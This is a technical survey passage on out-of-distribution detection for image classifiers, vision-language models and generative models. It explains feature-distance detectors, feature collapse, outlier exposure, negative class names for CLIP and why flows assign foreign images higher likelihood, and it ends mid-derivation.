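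Deep nearest neighbours drops the Gaussian assumption. The detector stores the normalised features of the training images and scores an input by the negative distance to its $k$-th closest neighbour. This helps when a class forms separate groups. Suppose one feature has values near −5 for cats photographed by day and near 5 for cats photographed at night. A foreign input at 0 lies on the class mean and gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, but it is about 5 away from every training image. However, ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so the detector may miss a small departure in a direction where the training data hardly vary, like (0, 0.5) above.

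The flexibility also has drawbacks. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that the stored set does not reduce to a fixed-size summary, and that updating it usually means maintaining a search index. Their own detector is a compromise that divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored activation in each cluster. One version of the score counts how many of an input's activations fall outside the ranges for the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class.

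ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the main subspace of the training features, meaning the set of directions that contain most of their variance, and splits a new input's features into a part inside this subspace and a residual $r$ outside it. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe it, the size of the residual becomes an additional, "virtual" logit. A constant $\alpha$ brings it to the scale of the real ones, and the softmax then assigns the virtual class a probability:

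$$
p_{\text{virtual}} = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert} + \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}
$$

A high $p_{\text{virtual}}$ indicates an OOD input. The logarithm of $p_{\text{virtual}}/(1-p_{\text{virtual}})$ is $\alpha\lVert r\rVert + E(x)$, where $E(x)$ is the energy at $T=1$. ViM therefore ranks inputs by their energy plus a penalty for distance from the main subspace. This penalty can detect feature changes that do not affect the logits. ViM assumes that ID features lie close to a flat subspace, and the user must choose its dimension.

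The detectors need different amounts of computation per input, mainly because of what each one stores. The table gives estimates for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. Each detector performs about one multiplication per stored number for each input, if the nearest-neighbour search compares the input with every training image.

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored |
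|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | 1,000 class means and one matrix | 6.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a global mean and matrix | 10.4 million |
| Nearest neighbours | features of every training image | 2.6 billion |
| ViM | directions outside the main subspace | up to 4.2 million |

The network needs about 4 billion multiplications per picture, so the extra time matters only for the nearest-neighbour method. The features this method stores take up about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Search indexes and smaller samples of the training set reduce both the search time and the storage.

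Krumpl and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Their detector, PRISM, normalises the features of several layers, joins them into one vector and finds the main subspace of these vectors. It then multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace by the squared residual outside it. PRISM needs no tuning on OOD data. A drawback of the product is that a very small residual can offset a large distance inside the subspace.

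No variant suits every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that which detectors were competitive depended on the geometry of the trained features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. They used eight such measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network without any OOD data. When they fitted the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another, the shortlist's average shortfall from the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the strongest fixed choice's.

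### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

No score computed from the features can distinguish two inputs that have the same features. If a cat-and-dog network gives an image of a horse exactly the same features as an image of a typical dog, then the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest neighbours and the ViM residual are the same for both images. Researchers call this feature collapse. Ordinary training does not prevent it, because the loss rewards the network for separating cats from dogs but not for keeping horses apart from either.

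One remedy is to train the network so that different inputs stay apart. The usual goal is a pair of bounds on how much it may shrink or stretch distances:

$$
L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert
$$

The lower bound, with $L_1 > 0$, rules out collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes to the input from causing large jumps in the features.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) adds a term to the loss that penalises the network if its output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. It scores an input by how close its features are to the nearest learned class centre.

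SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) instead constrain the layers. Both use residual blocks, which add a learned change $g(x)$ to their input $x$. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector, so that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c<1$. The block's outputs then differ by at least $(1-c)$ times that distance, because the change in $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the distance. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases away from the training features. DDU keeps the ordinary last layer and, after training, fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class. It then scores an input by the density of its features under these Gaussians.

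The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, one block keeps at least half of the distance between two inputs, but for ten blocks the guaranteed minimum is only about a thousandth. The lower bound also cannot hold for a complete image network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, because any continuous map of this kind must give some different images the same features. The distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor measure of how much their content differs. If a cat moves slightly to the left, many pixels change while the content stays the same.

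All three methods run the network only once per input, so they need less computation at test time than an ensemble, but they require control over training. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to use separate Gaussians like DDU's as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-scale networks have not yet succeeded.

### Networks trained on a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that collapse is unavoidable when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. The paper argues that a network trained on such images loses all information about the domain because that information does not help to tell the classes apart. For example, a network can classify tissue types without features that distinguish tissue from other subjects.

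Their theorem divides an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of $x_y$. The network turns the image into a representation $z$. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. The theorem supposes that training minimises

$$
I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)
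$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This objective, known as the information bottleneck, penalises information about the image and rewards information about the label. The theorem considers only representations that keep everything the image reveals about the label. The core of the proof is short:

1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy of $z$.
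2. Every representation under consideration carries the same information about the label. The second term is therefore constant, and the representation with the lowest entropy wins.
3. Because $z$ must determine the label, its entropy cannot be lower than that of $y$. It reaches this minimum only if it contains the label and nothing else.
4. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$. Therefore $I(x_d;z)=0$.

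For four equally common tissue types, the label has an entropy of two bits. A representation that also recorded one independent yes-or-no fact about the domain would need three bits and would not predict the label any more accurately.

The argument is valid for this objective, but the usual training loss doesn't penalise information about the image. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. The third step also proves more than they need, since it removes every difference between images of the same class, including differences unrelated to the domain. The independence assumption is doubtful for real pictures. In food photographs, for instance, lighting and tableware may well vary with the dish.

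The theorem also leaves a gap because its mutual information covers only training images, while a detector must handle inputs from outside the training domain. Suppose a domain feature $x_d$ always lies between 0 and 1 in training, and the network adds $10\max(0, x_d-1)$ to one of its features. This term is zero for every training image, so the representation contains no information about $x_d$. But a foreign image with $x_d=5$ shifts that feature by 40, which would show up in any distance score. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a useful response, but the theorem does not rule it out.

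Yang, Kar and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets. They held out a third of the classes in each and trained networks on the rest. The OOD inputs were either images of the held-out classes or images from eight outside datasets, including handwritten digits and street scenes. They treat OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on each dataset from public ImageNet weights, and for a nearest-neighbour detector that uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad collection of images. The averages exclude one dataset of rock photographs as an outlier.

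| Detector | Colon tissue, outside images | Satellite, outside images | Food, outside images | Average, outside images | Average, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.0% | 49.8% | 63.7% | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 12.5% | 13.7% | 52.1% | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2% | 31.3% | 62.7% | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 79.7% |

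At the threshold where the softmax baseline caught 95% of the outside images, it also wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary tissue slides. The paper's abstract reports 53% for handwritten digits, but this is the average over all eight outside datasets. The detailed results give 38.2% for digits alone.

The Mahalanobis results contradict the strict form of the claim. The softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance are both computed from the features of the same trained network, yet the distance reduced the FPR95 on tissue from 53.0% to 12.5%. The features must have retained a good deal of information about the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues extend their argument to partial collapse with Fano's inequality, which implies that too little information forces a high error rate. They acknowledge that a high error rate does not prove the information is missing, because a poor score may not use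 information that is present.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same group, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) make the more plausible claim that training suppresses the domain signal without erasing it. They measured the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions that share the variance. In six of eight single-domain datasets, it was close to the number of training classes. For colon tissue, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048.

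They also prove that ID and OOD inputs have nearly the same nearest-neighbour distances if their features are similar inside the main subspace and almost zero outside it. The second condition assumes much of the conclusion. In their own measurements, OOD inputs still had larger features outside the main subspace, on average, than ID inputs in 38 of 40 tests on ordinarily trained networks.

This fits the detectors' ranking. With outside images as the OOD data, the average FPR95 was 51.3% for the softmax baseline, 35.0% for nearest neighbours, 26.4% for ViM and 25.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. The surviving signal lies in directions where the training features vary little. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions extra weight and ViM measures them separately, while ordinary distance does neither.

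The group then tried to preserve more of the signal by training the network to predict DINOv2's features alongside its usual task. They first removed the directions in those features that separate the classes. This training lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on outside images from 25.6% to 13.9%. For held-out classes it fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, so catching 95% of the images from unknown classes still meant flagging more than half of those from known classes.

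## Adding outside data: example outliers and large pretrained models

Predicting DINOv2's features lets a classifier benefit from outside images only indirectly. A more direct approach is to show it unfamiliar images during training and train it to make low-confidence predictions on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named this outlier exposure. The example outliers need no labels and can come from a different source than the OOD inputs the system will face later.

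### Outlier exposure

The method adds a term to the usual training loss. With $p_k(x)$ for the softmax probability of class $k$, training minimises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]
$$

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary classification loss, which falls as the correct class gets more probability. The added term is smallest when all $K$ classes are equally probable, so it pushes predictions on the outliers towards the uniform distribution. If a cat-and-dog network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a teapot, the expression in the last brackets is 2.31. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when each class gets 0.5. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training,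 the largest softmax probability serves as the score, as in the baseline.

They fine-tuned ordinary classifiers in this way and tested them on datasets they had not used as examples. The examples for the CIFAR and house-number networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Those for a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. The classification error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, but a network trained with the outliers from the start had an error of 4.26%.

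The averages hide large differences between test sets:

| ID data | Example outliers | OOD test images | AUROC without exposure | AUROC with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Web pictures | Icons and emojis | 0.964 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Web pictures | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | Web pictures | House numbers | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 | Web pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
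| 365 kinds of scene | ImageNet-22K | ImageNet-1K | 0.630 | 0.865 |
| 365 kinds of scene | ImageNet-22K | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

The gain can carry over to inputs that look nothing like the examples, since web pictures helped the house-number network detect emojis. But it nearly disappears when the test images resemble the training data more closely than the examples do. Pictures from ImageNet-22K helped the scene network detect other ImageNet pictures, but hardly helped it detect new kinds of scene. This is consistent with the loss, which only requires the network to separate the training images from the examples. A rough cue, such as one large object in the middle of the picture, may be enough for that, and new kinds of scene lack this cue.

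The result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Both datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from the example outliers, but other pictures of the same subjects could remain. Their code repository, *outlier exposure*, offers a smaller set of 300,000 images with no pictures of the CIFAR classes. However, leftover pictures should also have helped the CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 images, and that network gained almost nothing.

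Variety in the examples matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to examples from CIFAR-100, its average AUPR was 0.785 with 10 classes and 0.851 with 30, and further classes barely improved it. Cutting the number of web pictures to 50,000 made a negligible difference. Giving extra weight to the most difficult examples improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

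Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate when the inputs change in appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with outliers from TIN-597, a set of small photographs. Exposure improved detection on most semantic shifts but not on handwritten digits. Under covariate shift, it lowered classification accuracy by more than 10%. This may be because a sketched or blurred cat resembles the outliers in some respects, so the network learns to give it low-confidence predictions too.

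Some methods for autonomous driving paste foreign objects into street scenes and train the network to detect them. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of such methods, considers overfitting to the pasted objects the main risk and finds little research on how to choose them. Drawing the outliers from the same collection as the training data does not solve the problem either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as example outliers. Standard outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.858 but an FPR95 of 69.2%. The paper's variant lowered the FPR95 to 63.6%, but the AUROC also fell to 0.808.

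### Synthetic outliers

Real outliers may lie too far from the training data for a classifier to learn fine distinctions from them. *BootOOD* (2025) makes this point about detecting near-OOD inputs and adds that training the classifier to fit a wide variety of outliers can reduce its accuracy on ID data. Many methods therefore generate outliers close to the boundaries of the known classes.

Simple distortions of images do not work well as example outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to images, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. They also trained the classifier to be unsure about images near its decision boundaries, which they generated with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning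 the same network with real outliers then raised it to 0.972.

MixOE, which *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, blends real images of both kinds:

$$
\tilde{x} = a\,x_{\text{ID}} + (1-a)\,x_{\text{out}}
$$

With $a = 0.7$, for example, a blend might combine 70% of a dog picture's pixel values with 30% of a teapot picture's. The network learns to be less confident on such blends, which fill some of the space between the training data and the collected outliers.

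Another method, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), generates outlier features instead of images. It estimates the distribution of each class's features and draws outliers from low-likelihood regions, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). If the distribution is Gaussian, these regions are far from the class mean in Mahalanobis distance.

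The benefit of synthetic outliers can be small. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, list an average FPR95 on four far-OOD datasets of 41.3% for VOS and 39.9% for the energy score without synthetic outliers. Feature collapse may be part of the reason, since no synthetic outlier can separate horses from dogs if the network gives both the same features. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes generating outliers that are diverse, representative and distinct from the ID data as a key challenge.

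Modern image generators offer more variety. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) generates pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network, and reports better detection than methods that use real outliers. The generator brings in outside knowledge, although the paper presents the method as needing no data beyond the ID training set and the generated images. A generator can only draw a frog or an aeroplane if it has learned what they look like, and CIFAR-100 has no class for either.

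### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can counteract feature collapse. Training on thousands of classes gives a network features for many more distinctions than it would need to tell cats from dogs, and some of these features remain after fine-tuning on a narrower task. They may separate an unfamiliar class from the training classes it most resembles.

The influential paper *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC rose from an earlier best of about 0.85 to more than 0.96. Adding one example image of each CIFAR-10 class to the training raised it to 0.987.

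The pretraining images include cats, trucks and the other subjects in CIFAR-10, so the network had already been trained on these subjects even though they were OOD relative to CIFAR-100. The result shows that a network can detect when a subject from its pretraining data is not among the current classes. It is much weaker evidence about subjects that are absent from the pretraining data too, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect. A clean test would remove the outlier classes from the pretraining data.

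Fort and colleagues also gave this task to a human participant, who saw 20 pictures at a time and clicked on those that belonged to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers compare human familiarity with the pictured objects to what a large transformer gains from broad pretraining. The comparison is reasonable, but it also supports the objection, because a person who rejects a picture of a camel usually knows it is a camel.

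Broad features alone do not guarantee good near-OOD detection. In the single-domain experiments described earlier, DINOv2's features made it easy to detect images from outside the domain, but they did worse on held-out classes than features trained on the task itself.

### Matching images with class names

A vision-language model can detect OOD images from the names of the known classes. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training increased the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text and reduced it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

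The basic detector is maximum concept matching (MCM), which works in four steps:

1. Put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and encode it as a text vector $u_k$.
2. Encode the test image as a vector $h$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $h$ and every text vector.
4. Apply a softmax with temperature $\tau$ to the similarities, and use the largest probability as the score.

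$$
s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{k}\frac{e^{\cos(h,u_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,u_j)/\tau}}
$$

This requires no training on the task, and adding a class requires only its name. But the probabilities of the known classes still sum to one, so an image that belongs to none of them can get a high score if it matches one name slightly better than the rest.

NegLabel gives the softmax somewhere else to put the probability. It searches a large vocabulary for names that are unlike the class names and adds $M$ of them as "negative" names, with text vectors $v_m$. The score is the share of the total that goes to the known classes:

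$$
s_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,u_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,u_k)/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\cos(h,v_m)/\tau}}
$$

Suppose the known classes are "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", the negative names are "horse" and "teapot", and $\tau = 0.02$. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Photograph | cat | dog | rabbit | horse | teapot | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
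| Cat | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Horse | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

For the horse, scaling the exponentials so that the one for "dog" is 1 makes those for "cat" and "rabbit" 0.08 and 0.05. The MCM score is therefore 1/1.13, or 0.88, close to the cat's score. On the same scale, the exponential for "horse" is 12.2, which reduces the NegLabel score to 1.13/13.3, or 0.08.

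The fox shows a weakness of NegLabel. Neither negative name fits it, and because NegLabel adds up the known classes, the fox's resemblance to both cats and dogs raises its in-distribution score. MCM gives it the lowest score of the three photographs because the probability is split between the two class names. A longer list might include "fox", but NegLabel selects names that are far from the class names, so it may leave out those needed to detect near-OOD inputs.

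### Choosing better negative names

Xu, Xu and colleagues identify a different problem with how NegLabel selects names. NegLabel compares text with text, but CLIP was trained only to match images with text. So a name can be far from every class name and still be close to a photograph of one of the classes. In their example, a photograph of a triceratops matches "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matches the correct label. Many weak matches can also lower the score. If each of 2,000 negative names has one-thousandth of the correct label's weight, together they have twice its weight, and the score falls to about one third.

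The InterNeg method averages the image vectors of 16 training images per class and measures how far each average is from its own class name. It accepts a negative name only if the name is farther from every class average than that class's own name is. From these, it keeps the 2,000 with the largest total margin. During use, it also searches for a text vector that matches each image with a very low score, and adds that vector to the negative list if it passes the same distance check.

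The table shows their results for ImageNet-1K. The far-OOD figures are averages over four datasets of plants, animals, scenes and textures, and the near-OOD figures are averages over two datasets of objects outside the ImageNet classes. AdaNeg is an earlier method that also adapts to the test images.

| Detector | Far-OOD: FPR95 | Far-OOD: AUROC | Near-OOD: FPR95 | Near-OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
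| MCM | 43.9% | 0.908 | 79.0% | 0.601 |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 0.942 | 69.5% | 0.752 |
| AdaNeg | 18.9% | 0.967 | 67.5% | 0.767 |
| InterNeg | 14.0% | 0.974 | 65.4% | 0.822 |

InterNeg is the best of the four on both kinds of shift, but at this threshold it still accepts almost two thirds of the near-OOD images. Its near-OOD AUROC of 0.822 is the same as the figure listed for ASH, which only alters the activations of an ordinary classifier.

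Better names explain little of the improvement. The new selection rule alone lowered NegLabel's far-OOD FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1%, and most of the remaining gain came from adapting to the test images. Such unlabelled data can provably help under certain conditions, but adapting to it makes an image's score depend on which images came before it. Changing their order made little difference in the experiments. InterNeg needs no training on ID data, as Xu, Xu and colleagues say, but it does need the 16 labelled images per class.

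Example outliers remain competitive in some tests. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, outlier exposure has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.855 for InterNeg. On far-OOD data, InterNeg does better, with 0.964 against 0.814. One of the two near-OOD datasets is Tiny ImageNet, and the benchmark's usual example outliers come from a closely related collection. This similarity may partly explain outlier exposure's near-OOD score.

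A model can be good at detecting OOD images without being good at classifying ID images. *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (2024) reports an AUROC on CIFAR-100 of 0.794 for MCM, which uses CLIP, and 0.785 for outlier exposure. But CLIP labelled only 66.9% of the ID images correctly, compared with 81.3% for the classifier trained with outlier exposure. A developer could combine the two by using CLIP only to decide which images to reject and the other classifier to label the rest.

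Language models can also suggest the negative names. An earlier method, EOE, has a language model propose them from text alone. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-OOD, which uses LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD gives LLaVA each class name with a typical picture and asks for similar classes outside the task. For far-OOD detection, pictures of the known classes kept the suggestions too close to those classes, so MM-OOD starts from broad categories instead. It has LLaVA propose an outside name, generates a picture of it with an image model, and shows LLaVA that picture before asking for the final name.

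The score is the largest probability among the known classes minus a quarter of the largest among the negative names. Over four ID datasets of birds, cars, food and pets, MM-OOD had an average far-OOD FPR95 of 1.43%, compared with 1.65% for EOE and 1.59% for the maximum logit, which uses no negative names. Most of MM-OOD's advantage over the maximum logit came from the food pictures, and on pets the maximum logit was better, with 0.20% against 0.55%. These far-OOD tests are so easy for CLIP that they can hardly justify the extra models.

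### Which class names belong in the list

The list of accepted names matters as much as the negative one, especially when a model learns a series of tasks. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, call each task, with its images and class names, an environment. They analyse a simplified MCM that scores an image by its largest cosine similarity to any class name. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the average scores of ID and OOD images, and $\nu$ the sum of the two variances. They prove that, for a positive gap,

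$$
\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\nu}
$$

The proof subtracts the score of a random OOD image from that of a random ID image. The difference has mean $\gamma$ and variance $\nu$, so by Cantelli's inequality, the probability that it is zero or negative is at most $\nu/(\nu+\gamma^2)$. If the gap $\gamma$ is 0.05 and both scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the guaranteed AUROC is 0.76. Without measured variances, only the general limit $\nu \le 2$ applies, and the guarantee falls to about 0.001, which is too low to be useful.

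A second result is that keeping class names from old tasks in the list of accepted names can make the detector accept more images from those tasks, even though they are OOD for the current task. Adding a name can raise an image's largest similarity but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the share of old-task images accepted can rise but not fall. In the example above, "horse" was a negative name and helped the detector identify the horse as OOD. If "horse" were instead an accepted name kept from an earlier task, the horse's largest similarity would rise from 0.24 to 0.29, above the cat's 0.28.

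Sekeh and Wisell propose weighting the old names by how similar the two tasks are. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this gives no more misses than standard MCM at an adjusted threshold. The guarantee is limited because the two detectors may then accept different shares of ID images.

### Text classifiers and language models

Outlier exposure also works on text, at least for small models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews and used Wikipedia sentences as example outliers, which raised the average AUROC from 0.616 to 0.893. They also tested language models trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and treated a passage as unfamiliar if the model gave its words a low average log-likelihood. Exposure raised the AUROC against various kinds of web text from 0.812 to 0.992 for a model that predicts words, and from 0.775 to 0.863 for one that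 predicts characters. In all these tests the researchers knew what the model was trained on. Someone who uses a commercial language model often does not, and so cannot say which inputs are OOD for the model or choose examples certain to be outside its training data. They can still define ID by the task, for instance as questions customers have sent to a help desk, and fit a detector to those. The detector flags questions that are unusual for the help desk, but its output does not show whether the language model was trained on similar text.

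## Generative models that rate foreign images as more likely

Most of the detectors described so far depend on a classifier or a list of class names. A generative model needs neither, because it learns the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, from unlabelled examples. Rejecting low-density inputs, as Bishop did, makes sense because a classifier has few training examples near them. A density must also integrate to one over all possible images, so training that raises it for pictures of cats and dogs has to lower it elsewhere, presumably for pictures of other things. Researchers long considered images too complex for this approach, but by 2018 deep generative models could produce convincing pictures and compute a likelihood for any input.

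### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on three kinds of model. A flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image into a vector of the same length, which should follow a simple Gaussian distribution $p_z$. Its log-likelihood has two terms:

$$
\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|
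$$

The second term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate likelihood.

Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The table gives the averages for Glow, a flow model, trained on CIFAR-10 or on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

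| Training data | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases, the foreign images have a higher likelihood than the training images. For CIFAR-10, the gap between the two test sets is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,302 bits for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. A house-number image with average log-likelihood is therefore about $10^{994}$ times as likely under the model as a CIFAR-10 image with average log-likelihood.

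The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so outliers did not cause the result. The PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets. Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 slightly higher likelihoods as well. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout.

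The reversal disappears when the datasets trade places. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured both directions for Glow and for RealNVP, another flow:

| Training data | Foreign data | AUROC, RealNVP | AUROC, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
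| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| Handwritten digits | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

A detector that flagged high likelihoods instead of low ones would do well on the first row and fail on the second. It would also accept random noise, to which the CIFAR-10 model of Nalisnick and colleagues assigned a low likelihood (15.8 bits per dimension). The same model assigned a uniform grey image a much higher likelihood (0.589 bits per dimension).

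### Curvature and variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the two terms of the flow's formula. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as expected, but the stretching term was higher by a larger amount. However, the reversal remained when they trained a flow whose stretching term is the same for every image.

They then asked when a foreign distribution $q$ will have a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution $p^*$. Near a point $x_0$, one can approximate the log-likelihood by a constant, a slope $g$ and a curvature matrix $H$ of second derivatives:

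$$
\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0)
$$

The next step is to average this over $q$ and over $p^*$ and subtract. The constant cancels. If both distributions have their mean at $x_0$, the slope term averages to zero, which leaves only the curvature and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$:

$$
\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \,\text{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}
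$$

Around a peak, the log-likelihood curves downwards, so $H$ is negative. If the foreign images vary less than the training images, the difference between the covariances is also negative, and the product is positive. In other words, an image becomes less likely as it moves away from the average image at the peak, so a set of images that stays closer to that average loses less likelihood.

A one-pixel example shows both the reversal and the asymmetry. Suppose the training values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits them perfectly with a Gaussian. Its log-density is a constant minus $x^2/2$, and the subtracted term averages 0.5 over the training data. For foreign values with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the term averages only 0.125, so they score higher than the training data. If the model instead fits the narrower data, its log-density is a different constant minus $2x^2$. The subtracted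 term then averages 0.5 for the narrower data and 2 for the wider data, so the detector correctly scores the wider, foreign data lower.

House numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but smaller variances. The sums of these variances over all pixel positions are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the flow with the constant stretching term, the predicted gap is

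$$
\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)
$$

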